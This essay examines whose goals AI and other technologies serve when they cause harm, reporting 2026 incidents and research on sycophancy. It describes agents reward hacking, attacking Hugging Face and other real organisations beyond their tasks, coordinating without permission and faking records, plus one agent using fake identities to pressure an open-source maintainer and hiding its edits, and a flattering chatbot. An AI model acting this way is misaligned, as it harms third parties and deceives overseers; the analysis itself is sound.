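A better-known example is weaker than it looks, because no single agent lost a message board and then rebuilt it. The agents' heavy traffic crashed the package store on 4 July, and OpenAI's rebuild of the store erased an earlier message board. Agents had a new board running by 8 July, but they were newly started and could not read the erased messages. The model did have a strong tendency to set up message boards.

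OpenAI both made and used these agents. It wanted to know what its models could do, and a faked pass would have misled it. The agents were therefore pursuing a goal that OpenAI did not share, which makes the damage to Hugging Face contrary-goal harm.

The agents did not attack by mistake either. METR found that some agents stated that the attack was outside their task, and it found no agent that decided the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. A few refused to take part. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none did.

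Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face was a third party, as was a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose system the agents took over and used to launch the attack. OpenAI was also a victim, because by 19 July agents had full administrator access to one of its research clusters, although the company says no customer data was affected.

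### Why the agents did it

According to OpenAI, reward hacking was a primary cause. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and scoring code, and training reinforced this behavior. In one example from the company's investigation, an agent meant to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward, though it had briefly questioned whether this was allowed.

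ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents work for days. An agent that tended to persist was likely to try something it shouldn't when given an impossible task and plenty of time.

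Reward hacking does not explain why the agents helped one another. Many shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt but might help the rest. A few of these had already concluded they would fail, so they had little to lose. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messages came from training other agents to divide up work and communicate. Agents without permission to do this appear to have learned the habit as well. This looks like goal misgeneralisation, the same problem as in CoinRun, though OpenAI does not use the term. Helping other agents was useful in part of the training, and the model kept doing it where nobody wanted it to.

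The agents also took on goals from one another. In one case OpenAI described, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and went ahead.

Outsiders can't fully check this account of the causes. METR's researchers had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and could not run the research model. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse them. They could not rule out that it misled them. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts also contained false entries that agents had made while testing ways to fake their records, though all those METR noticed were small and obvious. The attack and the number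 of messages are well established, but the figures on motive are rough.

Some people object to blaming the agents at all. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that people had decided to switch off safeguards and that the AI had followed the instructions in its prompt. He was right about the safeguards. OpenAI later found that agents could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. It also admitted that one of its teams had noticed the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not realise how significant they were.

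Cools spoke in July, before METR's report, and his point about the prompt has not held up. The agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used another method. OpenAI can be responsible for what happened even though the agents were pursuing a goal it did not share, just as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory was responsible for its program.

*OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributes the attack to a "malfunction". The monitor carries a disclaimer that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views. Like the classification in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the word groups skilful work towards the wrong goal with faults such as a broken sensor, though it is reasonable in everyday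 speech. OpenAI at first regarded the attack mainly as a security problem, but says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it now sees the attack as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

### Claude's attacks on three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own security tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that versions of Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic found these incidents among 141,006 test runs, and that the earliest dated from April. In each test, Claude had to find a piece of secret data on a fictional network. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and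 Irregular, the company running the tests.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes a test in which the fictional target shared its name with a real internet domain. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get into the fictional company, found the real company and broke into it instead. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. In two of those runs, it wrongly concluded that the testers had included the real company on purpose. This was the only incident in which a model continued after deciding that its target was probably real.

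In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that it expected the fictional company to install. Publishing it required an email address, which required a phone number. Claude tried a free phone service, then several ways of paying for a number, and finally found an email provider that didn't require one. Unlike the second message board at OpenAI, this was the work of a single agent. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package, including one at a security company, and Claude used that company's passwords to get further into its systems.

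The third model, which Anthropic was using for internal research, stopped when it recognised that it had reached a real system. According to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*, Anthropic said it found no evidence of any model "pursuing a goal of its own". The company said the models did what the test required, in most cases wrongly believing the environment was not real.

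That description fits most of what Anthropic reported. Mythos 5 passes the blocked-route test, but the testers had given it the goal of finding the data. Where a model sincerely believed a real company was part of the exercise, the harm most resembles a malfunction. Like MCAS, the model acted on false information, in this case from its own developer.

The description fits Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic wanted Claude to get secret data from a fictional network, not to go on attacking a company that Claude had judged to be real. As with Wiener's bottle factory, a system's goal can conflict with its maker's even if it grew out of the task the maker set. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the more reassuring description, although it published the example that fits that description worst.

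### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a similar problem in its own work on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

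In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions led to real-world harm.

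AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive people, but deception was one of the methods it found when others failed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because the agent acted the same way in other runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, thinking that models trained to behave well might not need the instruction.

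Since both of Sol's actions came from a single run, Mythos 5 must have taken its 17 actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. These figures show that Mythos 5 could behave like this, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often it would, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. A single agent took most of the actions during one long effort.

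AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, as testers often do to find out the most a model can do. AISI still doesn't know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its findings so far are mixed.

### Tests and ordinary use

All these incidents happened in tests that asked models to break into something, usually with safeguards switched off and sometimes with an impossible task. A customer who asks an AI model to plan a holiday is in a very different position. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that normal safeguards help a great deal, and Anthropic found only three incidents in its 141,006 runs. That rate is hard to apply elsewhere because it depends on how many of those runs were likely to lead the model to go too far.

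The victims, however, were not part of any test. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI configured its agents, and the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code had not volunteered for an experiment. A company under competitive pressure may also run its newest models internally long before their safeguards are ready, so people outside the company may face the greatest risk before the product has any customers.

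It is also unclear whether anyone would have counted such incidents a year earlier. Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and Anthropic's own first incident had gone unnoticed since April. Reuters reports that two of the three organisations did not know Claude had been in their systems until Anthropic told them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

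## Harms that fit both descriptions

Ethyl wanted to sell its lead additive, and OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, so those two harms are easy to sort by whose goal the behaviour advanced. Other harms are harder to sort because a maker's goals can conflict. Suppose a newspaper editor tells her staff to win more readers and never to exaggerate. She then buys software that tries several headlines on each story and keeps the one that gets the most clicks. The software soon favours headlines that exaggerate. This serves one of her goals and defeats the other, and whether she says she wanted it may depend on whether anyone has complained.

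### The GPT-4o update

In a similar case, OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

When OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning, it scores their replies with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward replies that agree with them. OpenAI made other changes at the same time, including to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial alone,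 but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update then did well in most of its tests, including OpenAI's fixed sets of questions and a trial with a small number of users. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users preferred the replies of this version, which staff called HH, to those of several other candidates and were more likely to come back the next day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022, so it had to weigh its testers' impressions against the good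 results, and it relied on the results.

Users outside the test complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed its own overreliance on short-term feedback.

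The harm can reasonably be called as-designed, because OpenAI wanted people to return to ChatGPT, and by April their return rate had become an important measure of success. Users in the test also liked the replies they got. But the harm can also reasonably be called contrary-goal, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew HH within days despite its good numbers. On this reading, approval was a proxy objective for usefulness, and flattery was like the bottles that kept coming after Wiener's warehouse was full.

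That second reading holds only if the model had a goal, and nobody has shown that it did. Training selected replies that won approval, but the finished model may only have learned a habit of praising people. If so, and if the habit had served nobody, it would have been a malfunction. OpenAI chose HH for the numbers that flattery helped to raise, so as-designed is probably the best label for it, though only narrowly.

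OpenAI's next step is easier to classify. It went back to a version from late March, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the version OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. From then on the flattery was an expected side effect, like the nitrogen oxides from Volkswagen's cars.

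HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of the serious harm that people attribute to ChatGPT that year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. When their article appeared, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis and how often it worsened an existing one. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT.

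In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated people less and pushed back against delusions. Some users said they had lost a friend. After protests, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep it (Small, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, 2026).

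### What flattery does to the people who receive it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its replies 9 per cent higher. These users were satisfied, and some of the harm fell on the friend or relative who did not get an apology.

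Knowing about the flattery may not be enough to protect users. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, says users are aware that models flatter them (Stanford University, 2026), but he thinks the replies affect them anyway (Fortune, 2026). *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated users who revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory recommends. Those who suspected flattery became certain of something false much less often than those who didn't, but generally still more often than they would have with a chatbot that made errors without flattering them.

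The effects of flattering chatbots on relationships look small over a few weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 people either talked regularly about personal matters with one of three chatbots for three weeks or used none. People with the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than people with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent just as much time with others. In a further experiment, a single flattering conversation did not make people blame the other party to a conflict any more than a neutral one did.

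That seems to conflict with the results on apologies, possibly because of what the flattering reply was compared with. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the reply that did not flatter took the view of Reddit users who thought the person was in the wrong. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from criticizing one group, not only from flattering the other.

In the largest experiment on whether flattery also distorts practical decisions, talking to a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that 1,500 people each did ten tasks from a set of 30, which included investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then decided. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63 per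 cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the conversations shifted people away from their leanings by 0.22 standard deviations and made them more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the conversations to push people further towards their initial leanings.

The most likely reason is that even a flattering chatbot mentions things the user hadn't thought of. This benefit shrank, though, when the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment with novices solving problems, the less flattering of two chatbots also corrected more of the novices' mistaken beliefs. A chatbot can therefore be better than no advice but worse than it could easily be.

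Users seem content with roughly the flattery they already get. In Ibrahim and colleagues' last experiment, 54.6 per cent chose a flattering chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one, mostly because they felt it understood them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary model with versions they had instructed to be flattering or objective. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 82 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 60 per cent. People still rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying, though it changed their opinions no more or less often. They rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one.

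A company therefore gains little by adding flattery, but risks losing customers to a rival that keeps it if it takes the flattery out. The flattery can stay even if no one at either company wants anyone to be deceived. None of these experiments can provide much evidence about rare breakdowns, which would hardly ever appear in a sample of a thousand people.

### The last step in a chain of causes

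In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made an influential argument about competitive pressure of this kind. They objected to sorting AI's risks into accidents and misuse. An investigator who looks for an accident finds the system that failed, and one who looks for misuse finds the person who abused it. Either way, they argued, the search stops at the last step in a chain of causes, and so do remedies such as better engineering or punishing the culprit. People may have had more chances to intervene earlier, when a pressure such as competition gave everyone involved a reason to take risks.

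Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Railways let a government bring huge armies to the frontier within weeks, but the timetables interlocked, so it was hard to mobilise slowly or only in part. A government that waited while its neighbour mobilised might lose the war before its own army had assembled. So even a government that only wanted to defend itself had a reason to mobilise early, and its neighbours felt threatened when it did. The trains ran as their operators intended, and nobody misused them.

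Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, and an episode from 1 August 1914 shows why. That day the German emperor asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east against Russia instead of west against France, and Moltke told him it could not be done. The general in charge of the railway section later published a book arguing that it could have been done. If he was right, the generals' refusal to consider another plan constrained the army more than its timetables did.

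The other main example is recent and better documented. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to later findings that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the braking off because an oversensitive brake would have made the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

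The US National Transportation Safety Board published its final report in November 2019, after their article. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator Uber employed to take over in an emergency was looking at her phone, which the board named as the probable cause. The death therefore involved a malfunction, a careless operator and a safety feature that engineers had turned off to serve the company's goals, and no single heading covers all three.

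The crash is a weaker example of structural harm than the railways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think a structural view is most useful where changing one party's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. The pressure on Uber helps to explain why it turned off the emergency brake, but it could still have left the brake on, which would probably have saved Herzberg whatever its rivals did.

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone proposes treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate class of risks. On this view, asking what share of the danger from AI is structural makes no sense, because incentives contribute to almost every accident or misuse. This sensible approach explains how one crash can have both a technical and a structural cause. A narrower term is still useful for cases like the railways, where changed incentives lead to harm without misuse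 or malfunction, so this report continues to use "structural risk" in that sense.

### The dispute over "accident" and "misuse"

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge, went further than Zwetsloot and Dafoe. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he asked people to stop dividing existential risks (risks of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) into accidents and misuse without heavy caveats. He thought that "accident" excuses developers by suggesting that nobody could have foreseen the harm, while "misuse" suggests that someone intended it. He thought neither word describes the likely case, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk of destroying it in return for a large personal benefit. He compared most of the danger to climate change.

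Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that it was worth distinguishing between an AGI that kills everyone when the people who switched it on did not want that and one that does so when they did. He found that newcomers tend to assume a speaker means the second case, even when the speaker repeatedly insists on the first. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, agreed that the concept was natural even if the wording was poor. If a would-be dictator built an AGI and failed to align it, Bensinger would count the resulting disaster as an accident, because the dictator's wishes make no difference if the machine doesn't follow them.

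Krueger asked whether developers "intend" only the outcomes they seek, or also those they know could follow from what they are doing. In his view, a known side effect is not an accident. The phrase "as designed" has the same ambiguity between means and side effects, which neither Byrnes nor Bensinger resolved.

Part of the disagreement was only about wording. Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's plan for safe AGI, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural", rather than "accident", was the word that excused people, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point.

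Byrnes and Krueger also disagreed on substance. Byrnes described a war in which both sides use AGI and the fighting kills everyone. Each system does what its generals want, which is to defeat the enemy, so he would call this neither an accident nor misuse, and he agreed that the two words make a bad dichotomy. But he still thought his own distinction between what designers want and what they don't was "pretty solid". Krueger answered that it was less solid than it looked, because the designers in Byrnes's war would not have intended human extinction either. Byrnes regarded such cases as exceptions. He worried most about an AI system that seizes power and kills everyone, which would clearly be something its designers did not want.

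Byrnes is right that people need to know what a system was trying to do, because the repair depends on it. His warring machines would obey an order to stop, if anyone gave it in time, whereas a machine pursuing its own goal might resist. Krueger is right that knowing this doesn't show how careless the developers were. A commenter on Whittlestone's essay offered a legal scale for judging that, which runs from intent, through a known side effect, recklessness (knowing there is a chance of harm) and negligence (failing to see a chance one should have seen), to a true accident.

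The same case can fall on both scales. In everyday terms, OpenAI was at least negligent about HH, because it had a rule against flattery but no test for it, and perhaps reckless, because its own testers had complained. When it restored the March version, the flattery was a known side effect. The Uber engineers were probably reckless. Krueger wrote that he found it hard to imagine they hadn't realised that switching off the brake would make the car less safe.

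### Corporations as misaligned machines

If an organisation can release a product that many of its own staff distrust, it may be wrong to look for one person who wanted the result. In a December 2017 talk at a hackers' conference in Germany, the novelist Charles Stross described corporations as slow artificial intelligences that have existed for centuries. Ted Chiang made a similar comparison that month in an essay for BuzzFeed News. He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI system told to pick strawberries that ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought that technology companies already pursue market share this single-mindedly, and that people in Silicon Valley who fear such machines are imagining their own companies in another form.

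The comparison explains much about HH. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted a model that flattered users. Engineers built the versions they were asked to build, the testing system ranked them by what users did, and managers followed a rule that normally worked. One team objected, but the user metric outweighed its objection. A manager who held out longer might have had to explain to a superior why she was rejecting a version that users liked. A company can thus keep pursuing a measurable target that none of its members cares about for its own sake.

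The owners may also dislike the result. A teacher's pension fund might own shares in a company whose factory pollutes the air at her school. The company earns money for her while also harming her, and nobody asks her which matters more. The harm is still as-designed, because the fund pursues profit on her behalf, but "what the owners want" leaves out much of what she wants.

Chiang's conclusion does not follow from the comparison, because a fear can be a projection and still be justified. If companies do pursue targets beyond the point where anyone benefits, they are evidence that the mechanism behind contrary-goal harm exists, which gives some support to the people he was mocking. But companies are also an awkward example for those people. Large companies can do things no individual can, they seek power, and their goals only partly match everyone else's, yet people have so far kept them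 more or less under control. Anyone who argues that any powerful system with the wrong goal would be fatal has to explain what makes corporations different.

One difference is that a company acts more slowly than software. It works through meetings, contracts and hiring, which take days or months, so outsiders often have time to respond. OpenAI's users complained on a Friday, and the company began to fix the problem on the Sunday. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, by comparison, attacked Hugging Face within three days. Software can also copy itself far faster than a company can train staff.

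Companies also depend on people, who may refuse an order, resign or talk to a reporter. Hill and Valentino-DeVries could write their article because dozens of employees spoke to them, some risking their jobs. Employees want different things from one another and from the company, which makes a large conspiracy hard to keep secret. Copies of one AI model might cooperate more closely than employees do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are mixed evidence on this, since a few refused to join in but none warned a human.

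The law gives people a third kind of control. A company exists because the law recognises it, and it needs courts to enforce its contracts and banks to hold its money. A state can fine it, break it up or imprison its directors. An AI program running on stolen computers would have no charter to revoke or directors to arrest. At present this difference is smaller than it seems, because the most capable AI systems belong to companies and a court can reach them through their owners. Legal control over companies is also imperfect because they can use their money to influence the law, as the long use of leaded petrol shows.

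The comparison therefore works best for AI systems that, like companies, are slow enough for people to follow, depend on human staff and are subject to the courts. It is of little use for systems with none of those limits.

| Case | Whose goal the behaviour served | Who could have stopped the harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | OpenAI's goal of daily use and users' wish for approval, but against OpenAI's own rule on flattery | OpenAI, by heeding its testers |
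| March version of GPT-4o, restored after the update | OpenAI's, which wanted the gains in maths and coding | OpenAI, at the cost of those gains |
| Railway mobilisation in 1914 | Each government's goal of not losing a war | The governments together, and perhaps one alone with more flexible plans |
| Uber crash of 2018 | Uber's goal of a car that looked good, though the faulty classification served nobody | Uber or the operator |
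| Byrnes's imagined war between AGIs | Each side's goal of winning | Both governments, by agreement |
| Company that pollutes for profit | Its owners', at least as investors | Managers, owners, regulators or courts |

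## The argument from the record of past harm

People who think that technology does most of its harm while serving somebody's goals often appeal to history. Their argument has two premises:

1. Most of the harm from past technology came from products working as designed.
2. Future technology, including AI, resembles past technology in the relevant respects.

They conclude that most future harm will come about in the same way. Like any prediction from experience, this could be false even if both premises are true, but it would still be the sensible thing to expect.

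### Yearly deaths

Deaths are a crude measure of harm because they leave out the IQ points lost to leaded petrol and the money that Robodebt took, but they are easier to compare than most other harms. Tobacco kills more than seven million people a year, including more than 1.6 million non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). Someone who thinks that smokers choose their risk could exclude smokers' own deaths, although over 60 per cent of smokers in the countries surveyed intend to quit. The deaths of non-smokers alone would still exceed the 1.16 million deaths from road crashes in 2025 reported in WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026).

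Estimates for fossil fuels vary much more, because doctors can't tell which heart attacks were caused by dirty air. Researchers have to model how many fine particles people breathe and how much those particles raise the risk of disease. The 2026 edition of the Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate change and health, attributes an average of 2.78 million avoidable deaths a year since 2016 to air pollution from fossil fuels, according to Gândul's *Raportul Lancet Countdown 2026. Schimbările climatice accelerează criza globală de sănătate*, a Romanian news report. Lelieveld, Haines and colleagues (2023), in *Air pollution deaths attributable to fossil fuels*, estimated about 5.1 million. Insurance Journal (2021) reports an estimate of 8.7 million by American and British scientists, who found low concentrations of particles deadlier than earlier studies had assumed.

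Malfunctions kill far fewer people than tobacco does, even in well-known disasters. Airline crashes kill a few hundred people in most years, and pilots' mistakes cause some of the crashes. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people within days and perhaps 15,000 or more in the end. When the Banqiao dam and others near it collapsed in China in 1975, the floods and the hunger and disease that followed may have killed 200,000 people, about as many as tobacco kills every ten days.

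Counting only famous disasters understates the harm from malfunctions, though. The International Labour Organization estimates that accidents at work kill about 330,000 people a year, and some of these involve faulty machines. The World Health Organization attributes more than three million deaths a year to unsafe medical care, such as wrong diagnoses, wrong doses and infections caught in hospital, which is more than the lowest estimate for fossil fuels. Most deaths from unsafe care probably result from people's mistakes rather than broken equipment, but a drug that kills a patient has not done what anyone wanted. Even if all of these deaths counted as malfunctions, tobacco alone would still kill twice as many people.

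Road deaths are hard to classify as either kind of harm. When American investigators examined more than 5,000 crashes from 2005 to 2007, they traced the last critical failure to the vehicle in about 2 per cent of cases and to the driver in 94 per cent. The last failure is not the whole cause, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued about accidents in general, but the finding does show that few of the cars had broken down. If a driver falls asleep and hits a cyclist, the car is working and the crash serves nobody's goals. A death in such a crash is closest to an expected side effect of letting tired people drive fast near others. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) reports that more than half of the people who die on the roads are pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and other vulnerable road users.

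### Side effects and benefits

The three largest tolls supporting the first premise come entirely from expected side effects, so the premise depends on whether such effects count as part of the design.

| Cause of death | Deaths a year | As designed if only ends and means count? | As designed if expected side effects count too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | More than 7 million | No | Yes |
| Air pollution from fossil fuels | 2.8 to 8.7 million | No | Yes |
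| Unsafe medical care | More than 3 million | No | Mostly not |
| Road crashes | 1.16 million | No | Mostly |
| Accidents at work | About 330,000 | No | Some |
| Firearms, outside war | About 250,000 | Mostly | Mostly |
| Airline crashes | A few hundred | No | No |

On the narrower definition, which excludes side effects, weapons cause almost all the deaths from technology working as designed. The firearms figure is an estimate for 2016, and war adds further deaths that vary greatly from year to year. Even so, weapons probably kill fewer people than mistakes and malfunctions do, so the first premise is probably false on this definition. It is true by a large margin on the wider definition, which includes side effects.

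The definition of "designed" matters less than it seems to when comparing as-designed and contrary-goal harm, because the table contains no contrary-goal deaths whichever definition is used. Even if lung cancer isn't counted as designed, it can't be blamed on a goal of the cigarette's own.

Subtracting benefits changes the result again. Fossil fuels supply 80.7 per cent of the world's energy, Gândul reports, and today's hospitals, farms and waterworks could not run without them or a replacement. They have surely saved more lives than would have been saved without that energy, even after subtracting the deaths they caused, but they still cause millions of deaths a year that clean power would prevent, which is why the Lancet Countdown calls those deaths avoidable. Fossil fuels can even reduce pollution in some homes. Lancet Countdown's *Air pollution and health* attributes about two million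 avoidable deaths in 2023 to dirty air indoors, and a family that cooks with bottled gas, itself a fossil fuel, breathes much less smoke than one that cooks with wood.

In most calculations of this kind, cars and medicine would also do more good than harm. Tobacco would not, because it gives its users some pleasure but saves hardly anyone's life. Tobacco would therefore supply most of the evidence for the first premise in a net count.

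Kasy's complaint is that one group gets the benefit while others are harmed. It is better to test a claim like this by counting the harm by itself, because a net figure doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. A child with asthma who lives beside a motorway, for example, breathes no better because an ambulance got a stranger to hospital in time. A government deciding whether to ban a technology does need the net figure.

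### What the AI databases count

AI has a much shorter record, which two public databases are meant to organise. The AI Incident Database collects reports of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects published descriptions of risks, and a recent edition contains 1,612 descriptions from 65 classifications.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains how the project classifies risks. The "entity" heading records whether a decision or action by a human or by an AI system causes the risk. Under "intent", a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. In the first edition, from 2024, 51 per cent of 777 risks came from AI systems and 34 per cent from humans. On intent, 35 per cent were intentional, 37 per cent were unintentional,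 and the rest fitted neither category.

The repository counts risks named in documents, not harms that have happened, so the 51 per cent figure doesn't show that AI systems do more harm by themselves than people do with them. A risk that has never hurt anyone counts as much as one that has hurt thousands, and it counts again each time it appears in another document. A similar list for electricity might well have more entries on nuclear meltdowns than on coal smoke, which has killed far more people.

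The two headings also don't show whose goal the behaviour served. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected to get into its systems, so their attack would probably count as AI-caused and intentional. So would a strike by a military drone that chose exactly the kind of target its commanders had described. But the attack was contrary-goal harm, while the strike would be as-designed harm.

The AI Incident Database also uses MIT's headings, so it has the same gap. Its editors can also record each system's technology, technical failure and goal, meaning the job that people gave it, such as recognising faces. Looking for a technical failure makes sense when a self-driving car mistakes a pedestrian for something else, but less so when a social media feed keeps a teenager awake until two, because the feed may be working as designed.

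Incident reports are a biased sample. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system and think it worth reporting, and any of these steps can fail when a harm is slow and spread over millions of people. McGee (2026), in *Here Comes 'Death by AI'*, observes that more than 3,000 people were likely to die in car crashes between the Sunday he wrote the column and the next day, when most people would read it, and that such deaths get little coverage because they are so common. An attack by AI agents gets a lot of coverage because it is new. Reports therefore probably exaggerate the share of strange harms, though they can miss those too, as when nobody noticed Claude's first break-in for about three months.

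McGee adds that hardly anyone dies from the actions of an AI agent, apart from deaths in military uses and suicides that a chatbot may have made more likely. The military deaths are mostly as-designed harm, and the suicides are at least partly as-designed harm if the company kept a flattering model because people liked it. There are no proper totals, but AI's record so far seems to fit the first premise.

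### Machines without goals

The second premise is that AI resembles earlier technology in the relevant respects. It clearly does in one respect, because people with power still choose what most AI systems are for. Kasy's examples in the Literary Hub extract include systems that manage Uber drivers, screen job applicants and help decide which defendants stay in jail before trial.

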